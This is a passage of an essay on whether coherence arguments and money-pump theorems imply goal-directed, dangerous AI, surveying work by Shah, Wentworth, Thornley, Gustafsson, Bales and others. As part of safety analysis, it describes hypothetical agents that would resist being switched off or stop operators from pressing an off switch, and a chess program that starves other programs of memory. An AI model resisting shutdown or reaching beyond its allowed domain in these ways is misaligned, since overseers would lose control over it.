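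Shah applies this to a robot that just twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. The robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly the twitches it makes, but it doesn't follow that the robot is trying to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might stockpile spare parts and guard its power supply. If the random robot breaks down at step 60, the utility function that fits its behavior rewards breaking down then.

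The construction needs a correction if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. If departing from the policy once would keep the robot running for ten extra steps, the robot would lose 1 point and could gain 10. The function must therefore award no points after the first departure.

Shah concludes that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah also imagines an AI that can perfectly predict its deterministic world. It doesn't need lotteries, so the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange if transitivity alone made an AI dangerous. He still expects people to build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on how they are likely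 to design AI.

Kosoy agrees that the theorems don't imply goals. She reads the original argument as starting from an agent that has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right mathematics for it. Grace disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, asked whether the utility function is supposed to score states, which are snapshots of the world at one time, or trajectories, which are whole histories. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. These choices are intransitive if utility depends only on the traveller's location, but they can be consistent if it depends on the trajectory, because the traveller may like round trips.

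Ngo found problems with both options. Utility over states leaves out ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, because no single state has to contain a record of whether that happened. Utility over trajectories can represent such goals, but any sequence of actions, including the robot's twitches, maximizes some utility function of this kind.

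Even a utility function over states rules out less behaviour than it seems to. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so the final state differs from the first. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has, strictly speaking, responded to two different offers. People ignore such differences when they judge whether someone is consistent, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo concluded that formal coherence predicts real behaviour poorly and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

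One reader proposed repairing the claim by treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimizing process is likely to care about the difference. Nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, so all the patterns count as one outcome, and no utility function can single out the pattern that occurred. This gives the claim some content, but only by relying on facts about what optimizers care about, which the theorems don't provide.

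A more recent critic of Shah objected that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories, because when reinforcement learning bases rewards on later results, an agent that runs in circles scores badly. Another reader replied that this may well be true, but it is a separate premise. The argument for danger requires a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, as well as an argument about what such agents do. Training on results may be a good reason to think so, but the coherence theorems don't provide one.

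### Simple utility functions

Demski accepts that a utility function over histories can justify any behaviour. He suggests the real claim is that a simple utility function will tend to explain what highly capable agents do, even when no simple policy does. For example, he expects that when people face an unusual situation and have time to think, their goals and beliefs predict their behaviour better than their habits do.

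Ronny Fernandez similarly suggests in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximizer. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Adding a model of the world and a utility function would make the program longer without improving its predictions. By contrast, an observer can often predict a chess program's moves by asking what would help it win.

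Shah had considered a similar definition, but thinks an argument for danger based on it would also apply to harmless machines. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the machines have goals, but that gives them no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. This objection mainly affects the version based on what a particular observer finds useful, since a shortest program doesn't depend on anyone's technical knowledge. Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI system fits the definition, one may have to work out its behaviour first, and by then one could directly check whether it deceives people.

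The utility function has to be simple relative to the policy. Shah's construction gives a robot that twitches at every step a short utility function too, with one point per twitch until the first miss. Chess differs because the rules and the aim of winning take far less space to write down than a list of good moves for every position.

Demski's claim rules out nearly all policies, because they have no short description, whether in terms of goals or anything else. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions in each of 1,024 situations has 2^1024 possible policies, but there are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 binary digits. This doesn't show whether capable agents have policies that can be described briefly in terms of goals. Demski said he wasn't sure what the argument that they do would be, and that perhaps someone could build simplicity into the coherence arguments.

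The closest result comes from Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power. He proved that for most reward functions in a certain class, it is optimal to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a single final state and another leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. If each final state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the best of the four is behind the second door with probability 3/4.

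Turner's result depends on assigning rewards to states. If every complete history has its own random reward, and each action leaves the same number of histories possible, then every action is equally likely to be best. The result also concerns typical reward functions. A simple reward function need not be typical, and no theorem yet supports the simplicity claim.

### Stored values that must agree

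John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has looked for coherence conditions that some behaviour violates. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) compares an agent's value estimates to results that a program has stored for later use. For example, each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the previous two. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 as consecutive Fibonacci numbers, at least one of them is wrong, and one can tell without checking the rest of the list.

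Suppose an agent holds a cookie, a carrot or a pizza. At each step it can keep what it has or swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. Only what it holds at the end matters. Let a cookie be worth 2, a carrot 5 and a pizza 9.

| Holding | Value at the end | Value with one step left | Value with two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Carrot | 5 | 9 | 9 |
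| Pizza | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each value before the end must equal the highest value the agent can reach in the next step. This rule, a form of the Bellman equation, applies whatever the final values are. With one step left, a cookie has value 5 because the agent can keep the cookie, worth 2, or swap it for a carrot, worth 5. If the agent had stored 7 instead, that entry would conflict with the 2 and the 5 in the first column.

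Wentworth infers that a system whose stored values break the rule doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This goes slightly too far, because errors in stored values affect behaviour only if they change which option ranks highest. An agent that stores 7 instead of 5 still makes every choice correctly, because 7 is less than 9.

One can also test an agent's choices without knowing what it stores. Suppose the agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, even on the last step. Each of these last-step swaps is optimal only if the new food is worth at least as much as the old one. The agent's choices are therefore optimal only under a utility function that gives all three final states the same value, and under such a function any behaviour would be optimal.

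Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) generalizes this. If a policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A when both are available, it can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally valuable final states. The same holds for all the options in a cycle of choices. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, and one can rank these groups to fit the policy's choices. Numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function that the policy maximizes.

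The result also holds approximately. If the always-swapping agent's choices only have to come within 0.1 of the best available value, the three snacks must have values within 0.2 of one another.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent sees the complete state of the world.
- Each action has one certain result.
- Only the final state has value.
- Different paths can lead to the same state.

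If earlier steps can have rewards, the triviality problem returns, because any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a little randomness in the results of actions would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. Unlike Savage's theorem, theirs also doesn't derive an agent's probabilities.

The last assumption matters for the dispute over states and histories. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* imagines an agent that chooses Prize Room A if it enters by the front door and Prize Room B if it enters by the side door. These choices are inconsistent if the state is only the room, but consistent if the state also records the door, because Room A is then a different state depending on which door the agent used. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* pointed out that every language model is coherent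 if the state is the text so far and each action adds to the end of it, because there is then only one way to reach any given text.

Another commenter objected that the theorem assumes most of what coherence theorems are meant to prove, because it starts from an agent that values final states. Wentworth replied that the theorem concerns systems that make and carry out long-term plans. He argued that a system can have much deliberate effect on distant parts of the world only if it behaves approximately as if it had a utility function over those parts. The commenter answered that every system has distant effects, and that one can always find a measure that ranks its actual effects highest.

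Steve Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, gave the extreme example of restating a preference for never using one's little finger as an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, which the laws of physics allow in principle. He considers this an irrelevant technicality because real agents can reach the same measurable result in many ways. That seems right if someone specifies the distant goal in measurable terms beforehand. One can then use the theorem to identify behaviour that doesn't serve any such goal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to have one.

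The theorem also counts some harmless behaviour as incoherent. If an agent always keeps the snack it has when it could swap it for any other, each snack must be at least as good as every other, so all must have the same value. Yet this agent never pays for a swap or ends up with less than it started with.

### Utility over actions and limited domains

Many agents care both about distant results and about how they act. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* mentions Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to behave honourably at all times. A recent critique applies this point to the argument that coherent AI would be dangerous. In that argument, useful AI systems won't be exploitable, so they will maximize a utility function, and utility maximizers try to control the world. According to the critique, the link to utility functions holds, but maximizing one doesn't require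 controlling the world.

The main example is a trading program. One version maximizes profit. Another earns 1 point per decision if it makes the trade the first would make when that trade is legal, or doesn't trade when it is illegal. The second program also has a valid utility function, but extra money can't raise its score for any single decision. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that certain agents will use up resources in parts of the world they don't care about, but their proof assumes that extra resources would increase the agent's utility.

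Whether the second trader resists shutdown still depends on the details of the function. Suppose it can prevent its owners from switching it off. If it does, it loses 1 point now but can earn a point on each later trade, so it gains overall by resisting. The correction to Shah's construction removes this incentive too, because the trader then earns nothing after its first departure from the rule.

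An agent can also have a limited domain. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack its opponent's computer. In the discussion of Shah's argument, one reader described how even such a program could interfere with the machine it runs on. It might learn to search so many positions early in the game that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs, which leaves more memory for the search and improves the program's play. Training could reinforce this behavior even though the chess program has no model of other programs. The example is hypothetical and depends on how the search works, but it shows that limiting an agent's actions doesn't guarantee limited effects.

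The critique estimates that training an agent to have preferences over actions might cost about twice as much as ordinary training. Developers could first train an unconstrained agent, then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. A powerful enough unconstrained agent could do harm before the second one exists, though. Judging actions can also take longer than measuring results. For example, a firm learns its profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. MONA, an existing training method, avoids some of this delay by rewarding each action based on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of it. Nobody yet knows whether preferences trained this way would last if AI systems began designing their own successors.

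## What Dutch books and money pumps show about an agent

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2007 and 2008. He held that a system either has preferences that expected utility can represent or has "vulnerabilities" that make it waste resources. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have reason to remove them. Yudkowsky's argument that optimization removes costly behaviour leads to the same conclusion. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reduces the argument to two premises:

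- An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- A sufficiently capable AI won't accept any such series.

If both are true, a sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. Bales rejects both.

### Circular preferences

In Yudkowsky's example of a money pump, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a cent to replace a mushroom pizza with pineapple, then accept free switches to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves them one cent poorer.

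A customer who knew all three offers in advance would stop at pineapple, because they would realize that taking the onion pizza means ending up with mushroom, which they like less than pineapple. But a different series of offers would make even this customer lose money. Suppose the seller first offers an onion pizza for one cent. A customer who refuses can have a pineapple pizza for free, and one who refuses that too can choose between mushroom and onion, also for free. At the last step the customer would choose mushroom. At the second step they would therefore take pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom, and at the first step they would pay a cent for onion, which they prefer to pineapple. But they could have had the onion pizza for free by refusing the first two offers and choosing it at the last step. To avoid the loss, they would have to act against one of their preferences.

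### The missing theorem

The first premise requires an argument like this for every axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the premise in the theorems that people cite for it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't mention losses. The Dutch-book theorem does, but it restricts an agent's probabilities, not its preferences, so someone with coherent probabilities can still have circular preferences among pizzas.

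The closest candidate is the complete class theorem. Under this theorem, a policy that tells an agent what to do after each possible observation is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro also overlooks completeness in his derivation, and so treats any ranking without cycles as a complete ranking.

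Several readers objected to Thornley's title because all these theorems relate to coherence. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing premise.

### An egg and a wedding album

An agent that doesn't prefer either of two things isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Thornley tests for indifference by making one of them slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets another dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps. An agent that always has to choose something can still have them,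 because it can choose arbitrarily.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but don't resist being switched off. His proposal is less likely to work if capable agents tend to lose the gaps in their preferences.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B. It starts with A+ and accepts a swap for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then it accepts a swap for A, since it doesn't prefer B to A, and ends up a dollar poorer than it started.

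Unlike the pizza customer, this agent could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Following this rule, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse A and keep the album.

He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each step. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

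A reader found a flaw in the original rule. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for an even chance of $100, loses, and then gets an offer of $39. The rule forbids taking the $39 because it is worse than the $40 the agent turned down. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only if the agent hasn't learned the result of a gamble in the meantime.

Gaps also weaken the case for transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is *indifferent* between A and C, a dealer can exploit it. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another for A, and then trades A for C plus a dollar. It ends up with C again and is a dollar poorer. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, it may refuse the last trade, because a dollar may not be enough to make it give up A.

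A dealer could still offer such an agent a choice between A and C, wait for it to choose C, and then sell it B for a cent and A for another cent. An agent that foresees this will take A at once, and would even pay a cent to do so. One commenter found this suspicious, because the agent pays to avoid later offers that would only give it more options if it chose C. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it had. He also came to doubt that an advanced AI would know all its offers in advance, and the money pump works without that assumption.

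### Whether lost options should count

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended all four axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He assumes completeness when arguing for the other three, so those arguments depend on his case for completeness.

Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. By the time the agent with the album is offered the egg, the dollar is gone, so taking the egg can't be irrational. But making both swaps is irrational, and he assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The mistake must therefore be the first swap. In general, an agent must keep A+ whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A and B. He uses this requirement to construct a second pump in which the agent has no rational way to avoid the loss.

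Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that the AI's choices will *in fact* depend only on what can still happen. This premise is false of an agent that follows his rule. Another reader objects to Gustafsson's requirement itself. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. They can take a banana now or go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The requirement tells them to take the banana now, but they can safely go on and take the apple. The requirement seems sensible only for people who can't trust themselves to avoid the worse banana.

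Yudkowsky joined the discussion and offered to supply the missing theorem. He said that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump, and he expected the agent not to object. Thornley answered that an agent with his rule does object when a swap would complete the pump. Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that is neither coherent nor dominated. The owner of the egg differs from a rock because it takes every free dollar and refuses only the swap that would cost it one. But Thornley described his agent only in terms of A, A− and B, and didn't say what a powerful AI of this kind would do.

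Another objection is that the rule makes the agent look as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up A+ for the album, it refuses the egg, just as an agent that preferred the album would. After a wide enough range of choices, its memory of what it has turned down would determine its choice between any two options. One participant in the discussion accepts this but points out that it might take a very long time or never happen. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

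### Several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent an agent with preference gaps. The agent prefers X to Y if every function in the set gives X the higher expected utility, and it has a gap if some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher. Suppose one function assigns 100 to the egg and 120 to the album, another assigns 120 to the egg and 100 to the album, and both assign 1 to a dollar. Both rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, but only the first ranks the album above either.

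*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) starts with a standard set of axioms for expected utility and removes completeness. The result is a convex set of expected utilities, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. The value of a prize can depend on the state of the world, but at least one member of the set must consist of an ordinary probability function and an ordinary utility function.

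The set also guides choices under risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and somebody tapes a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the agent can't say that the left box is better, because it can't compare egg plus dollar with album or album plus dollar with egg. But both functions give the left box an expected utility of 111 and the right box 110. Tomi Francis and Gustafsson defend preferring the left box in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). They argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, even if it might not prefer the result in any particular case.

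The first Jeffrey–Bolker axiom assumes completeness, so valuing events directly doesn't remove the need for it. Bradley proved a version of Bolker's theorem for incomplete rankings, in which a set of pairs replaces the single pair of a probability function P and a desirability function V. But a logical inductor has exactly one price for every sentence each day. Someone can therefore give up either worlds or completeness without giving up the other, and Demski gives up only worlds.

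Gaps in people's preferences can also mislead AI systems that learn from their choices. Developers often ask a person which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the person may then choose differently on different occasions, and the AI may interpret this as irrationality.

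### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth once thought that agents with gaps in their preferences could do perfectly well. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he modelled them as committees whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. Such a committee accepts a trade only if it prefers what it would get. This rule blocks Chang's pump, but Thornley points out that it can make the committee miss a gain. Suppose the committee has the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets the dollar.

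Wentworth changed his mind after an argument from another alignment researcher, Nate Soares. He and Lorell present it in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with themselves as the committee. They receive random offers to replace their current pizza and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they can gain by agreeing in advance to sometimes give up their vetoes. They set the probability of giving up each veto so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. Suppose that over many evenings the deal replaces ten mushroom pizzas with anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas with pepperoni. David gains 20 from the first change and loses 10 from the second, while John loses 10 from the first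 and gains 20 from the second, so each gains 10 overall. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit themselves to more complete preferences, until a single utility function describes them.

They acknowledge a tension in the model, since the members consider only the current trade when they veto trades but think ahead when they make the deal. Different beliefs about the coming offers could also prevent a deal. The gain seems to come from replacing shortsighted vetoes with a plan, which an agent can do without closing its gaps.

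Sami Petersen supports this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He considers an agent that compares whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another available plan or was worse than another at an earlier stage. It may follow any of the rest. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The proof also covers uncertainty, but if the probability of an event can depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, the agent also has to work backwards from its later choices.

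Petersen then asks whether such an agent gradually completes its preferences. He finds that it doesn't if later offers contain no new options. If they do, the agent can fill some gaps in its preferences, but not all. Suppose an agent can compare eggs that come with different sums of money, and can compare albums in the same way, but can't compare any egg with any album. However many offers it gets, its choice between the best egg and the best album remains open.

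Wentworth replied that the agent still picks one plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. An agent with no preference about its off switch might pick a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred hay.

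Both descriptions of the agent are accurate. If the committee can also choose between plans at random, any plan that can't be improved for one member without harming the other maximizes some weighted average of their utilities. So a single utility function fits whichever of these plans the agent follows, but the agent's preferences didn't determine which function. That matters for predicting an agent before it starts, though Wentworth's worry seems justified when it comes to controlling the agent afterwards.

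### Independence and continuity

The pump for independence uses a version of Allais's choices. Many people would take $1 million for sure over a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but would take a 45 percent chance of $5 million over a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is equivalent to tossing a coin and getting to choose from the first pair on heads and nothing on tails. Independence therefore requires the same choice in both pairs.

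Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines which prize the agent will get if a coin lands heads. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands heads, the agent now prefers the sure million and pays another cent to move the switch back, so it has paid two cents to return to the original setting. If the coin lands tails, the switch has no effect and the agent has lost one cent.

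Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, objects that the agent in this story stops caring about tails as soon as it sees heads. He thinks all arguments for utility functions assume something like this. An *updateless* agent evaluates its actions as parts of a plan and still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out. It pays one cent to move the switch and then leaves it there, because the whole plan still offers the 45 percent chance of $5 million that the agent preferred. It violates independence but doesn't suffer a sure loss. Garrabrant expects agents that are stable when they reflect on themselves to be updateless, so he considers utility theory a theoretical mistake, not merely a poor description of people.

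His objection and Thornley's rule both conflict with Gustafsson's view that only what can still happen matters. But updatelessness is more demanding than Thornley's rule, which only breaks ties. After heads, the updateless agent must pass up a sure million that it would have taken if offered the same choice without a coin toss. The objection also applies to Demski's alternative if the agent always takes the act with the highest desirability given what it has observed, because the agent then ignores possibilities it has ruled out.

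There is no money pump for violations of continuity. Bales considers an agent that refuses any chance of some terrible outcome, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of that outcome, and the same penny to avoid a chance of 0.1 percent or one in a trillion. The agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so its loss isn't guaranteed, though its choices may look foolish. It also isn't easy to cheat. If somebody promises it an infinite benefit for £100, it has to consider that they may be lying and that it could do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Benavoli and colleagues want an AI to violate continuity on purpose, by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over its other tasks.

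### Exploitable and exploited

An agent can be open to exploitation without anyone exploiting it. Bales observes that an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply the right goods. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only somebody with access to the mineral can profit from them. An exploiter who fails with a money pump can also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

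Making an AI immune to Dutch books and money pumps also has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to improve the AI's knowledge of finance, and maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in detail. An AI that designs its own successor may also not want it to be coherent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor has to drop one of these preferences, and if it prefers A to C, it may use resources to get A when the original AI wanted C.

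Some successful institutions, such as company boards, don't seem to need immunity to exploitation. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will push AI towards expected utility mainly in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk.

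### Pressure towards coherence

Grace also describes coherence as a pressure rather than something anyone can prove about an agent. The pressure can come from the agent noticing its own waste, from the people or processes that build it, or from more coherent competitors. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for no more than they had for $5.

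An observer could invent a utility function that rewards exactly these purchases. But if the program's only goal is for its user to have a gym membership and money, the invented function doesn't help it, and it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself moves the world further in one direction. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to change is, but it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

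In another essay, Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has any reason to give in to this pressure. The pizza customer loses a cent, but only through a series of switches that each seemed worth making, so Grace asks why they should change their preferences because of the lost cent instead of being satisfied with the improvements. Someone might also value an apple at exactly $1 and at exactly $2. They can sell an apple for $2 and then buy two apples with the money, and regard both trades as fair. Their preferences imply that one apple is as good as two, and by similar steps that almost anything is as good as anything else. They could then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more so. Grace asks why people nevertheless seem to become more coherent over time.

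Demski thinks the usual money pump story requires a magical dealer who can swap one reality for another. He prefers to treat "A is better than B" as a fact about how an agent deliberates. The agent starts with a default plan, thinks of an alternative, and switches if the alternative seems better. If its preferences run in a circle, it keeps switching from A to B to C and back to A, so it loses thinking time and never acts. It would do better to treat the three as equal and look for a fourth option that beats them all.

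This partly answers Grace, because an agent that never stops deliberating can't satisfy any of its preferences, whichever it considers most important. But Demski's reading is only an argument against cyclic preferences. An agent that can't compare the egg with the album keeps its default, and if it is considering the egg and then thinks of the egg with the dollar, it switches. It doesn't get stuck, so the argument gives it no reason to form a preference between the egg and the album.

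### Estimates with errors

An agent that assigns a number to every event can compare any two events, and its preferences can't be circular on any single day because numbers are ordered. It is still vulnerable if its estimates are inconsistent with each other, such as when its price for the whole differs from the sum of its prices for the parts, or if its estimates change without good reason.

Suppose A and B are both worth 5, but the agent's estimate of each is wrong by up to 0.02 and the errors vary from day to day. A dealer charges 0.01 to swap whichever one the agent has for the other. The agent swaps whenever the other looks more than 0.01 better. After a hundred swaps it has paid 1 and still has something worth 5.

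The agent can stop this by swapping only when the other option looks better by more than 0.05, since the errors can't add up to a difference of more than 0.04. But it will then refuse to swap A for B even if B comes with an extra 0.005. It still prefers B with the extra 0.005 to B alone, because the same error affects both. It therefore behaves as if it had a preferential gap between A and B. An agent that knows its estimates are rough may have a good reason to act as if its preferences were incomplete, though it will miss some small gains.

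A logical inductor can't protect itself like this, because it has to buy and sell at the same price. Its guarantee against unlimited losses applies only to efficient traders, which fits Bales's point that exploitation requires a capable exploiter.

An agent with limited computing power should correct a mismatch between its estimates if it is likely to lose more by leaving the mismatch than by using computing power to correct it. This gives it a reason to make its expectations fit together, but not to derive them from a utility function on worlds. The agent can value the dealer's pizzas, eggs and tickets directly, and it loses the same amount from mismatched prices whether or not it has ever assigned a utility to a world.

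## Measuring incoherence in theory and in AI systems

De Finetti's test has only two results, coherent and incoherent. An agent fails it whether it misprices one ticket by a cent or every ticket by half. Limited reasoners nearly always fail, so comparing them requires a measure of how incoherent they are.

### Loss as a share of the bets

The guaranteed loss is a poor measure of incoherence by itself because a bookie can double it by doubling the bets. An agent that pays 0.6 for a ticket on rain and 0.5 for a ticket on no rain loses 0.1 on one pair of tickets and 100 on a thousand pairs, but its prices are the same in both cases. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The bookie can choose the mix of bets that makes this ratio highest.

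The size of a bet can mean the most the agent could lose on it, the most the bookie could lose on it, or simply the number of tickets, whatever they cost. The three statisticians had used the first two in *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998). With several bets, one can either add up their sizes or use only the largest. For the rain tickets, the six combinations give these rates:

| Size of a bet | Sum of both bets | Largest bet only |
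|---|---|---|
| Most the agent could lose | 0.1/1.10 = 9.1% | 0.1/0.60 = 16.7% |
| Most the bookie could lose | 0.1/0.90 = 11.1% | 0.1/0.50 = 20% |
| Number of tickets | 0.1/2 = 5% | 0.1/1 = 10% |

The choice of divisor can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent. Suppose a second agent's only mistake is to pay 0.04 for a ticket on the false claim that 17 × 23 = 381. Its certain loss of 0.04 is also the most it could lose, so the first divisor gives a rate of 100 percent, as it would if the agent had paid 0.90. Dividing by the number of tickets gives 4 percent for the lower price and 90 percent for the higher one. At the lower price, the second agent is therefore far more incoherent than the first agent under the first divisor, but slightly less incoherent when we divide by the number of tickets. The number of tickets seems the better divisor for reasoners that can't check every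 calculation, because under the other one even the slightest doubt about arithmetic counts as total incoherence.

Counting tickets is odd too, because it treats a hundredth of a ticket that pays 100 as a hundredth the size of a whole ticket that pays 1, even though they are the same bet. Schervish and colleagues don't find this troubling, since an incoherent agent may price the two tickets inconsistently anyway.

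Adding up the bets also does not reflect how many mistakes an agent makes. If the agent makes the same mistake about rain in ten cities, it loses 1 on twenty tickets, and its rate is still 5 percent, because this method measures how bad the agent's worst mistake is. Dividing by the largest bet instead takes the number of mistakes into account as well, so the rate rises from 10 percent for one city to 100 percent for ten.

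These measures apply even to people who never state a probability. Suppose a scientist uses an instrument to find out whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always chooses a test with a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting 0. This test is the best choice only for someone who gives 0 a probability of 0.76 if the instrument's typical error is 1, or 0.67 if it is 2. The instrument's typical error is no evidence about the quantity, so the probability shouldn't depend on it, and the scientist's habit is incoherent. A bookie who offers to exchange one test for another can make the scientist lose up to 8.3 percent of what the scientist could lose.

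### Moving towards coherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel and the computer scientist Glauber De Bona have studied whether an agent benefits from becoming less incoherent even if it does not become fully coherent. *Settling the Unsettled* summarizes the argument of Staffel's book on the subject. Degrees of belief serve to guide action and to represent the world, and reducing incoherence can help with both.

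To measure how well prices represent the world, one can use the Brier score. For each ticket, take the difference between the price and what the ticket turned out to be worth, square it, and add up the results. A lower score is better. The coherent prices closest to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, and the middle row of this table is halfway there:

| Prices for rain and no rain | Sure loss per ticket | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
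|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 5% | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | 2.5% | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The agent becomes less exploitable and more accurate whatever the weather. Going halfway achieves half of the possible reduction in its sure loss and three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy. Babic reports in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that De Bona and Staffel proved that, under fairly general conditions on the score, every incoherent set of beliefs has a less incoherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case.

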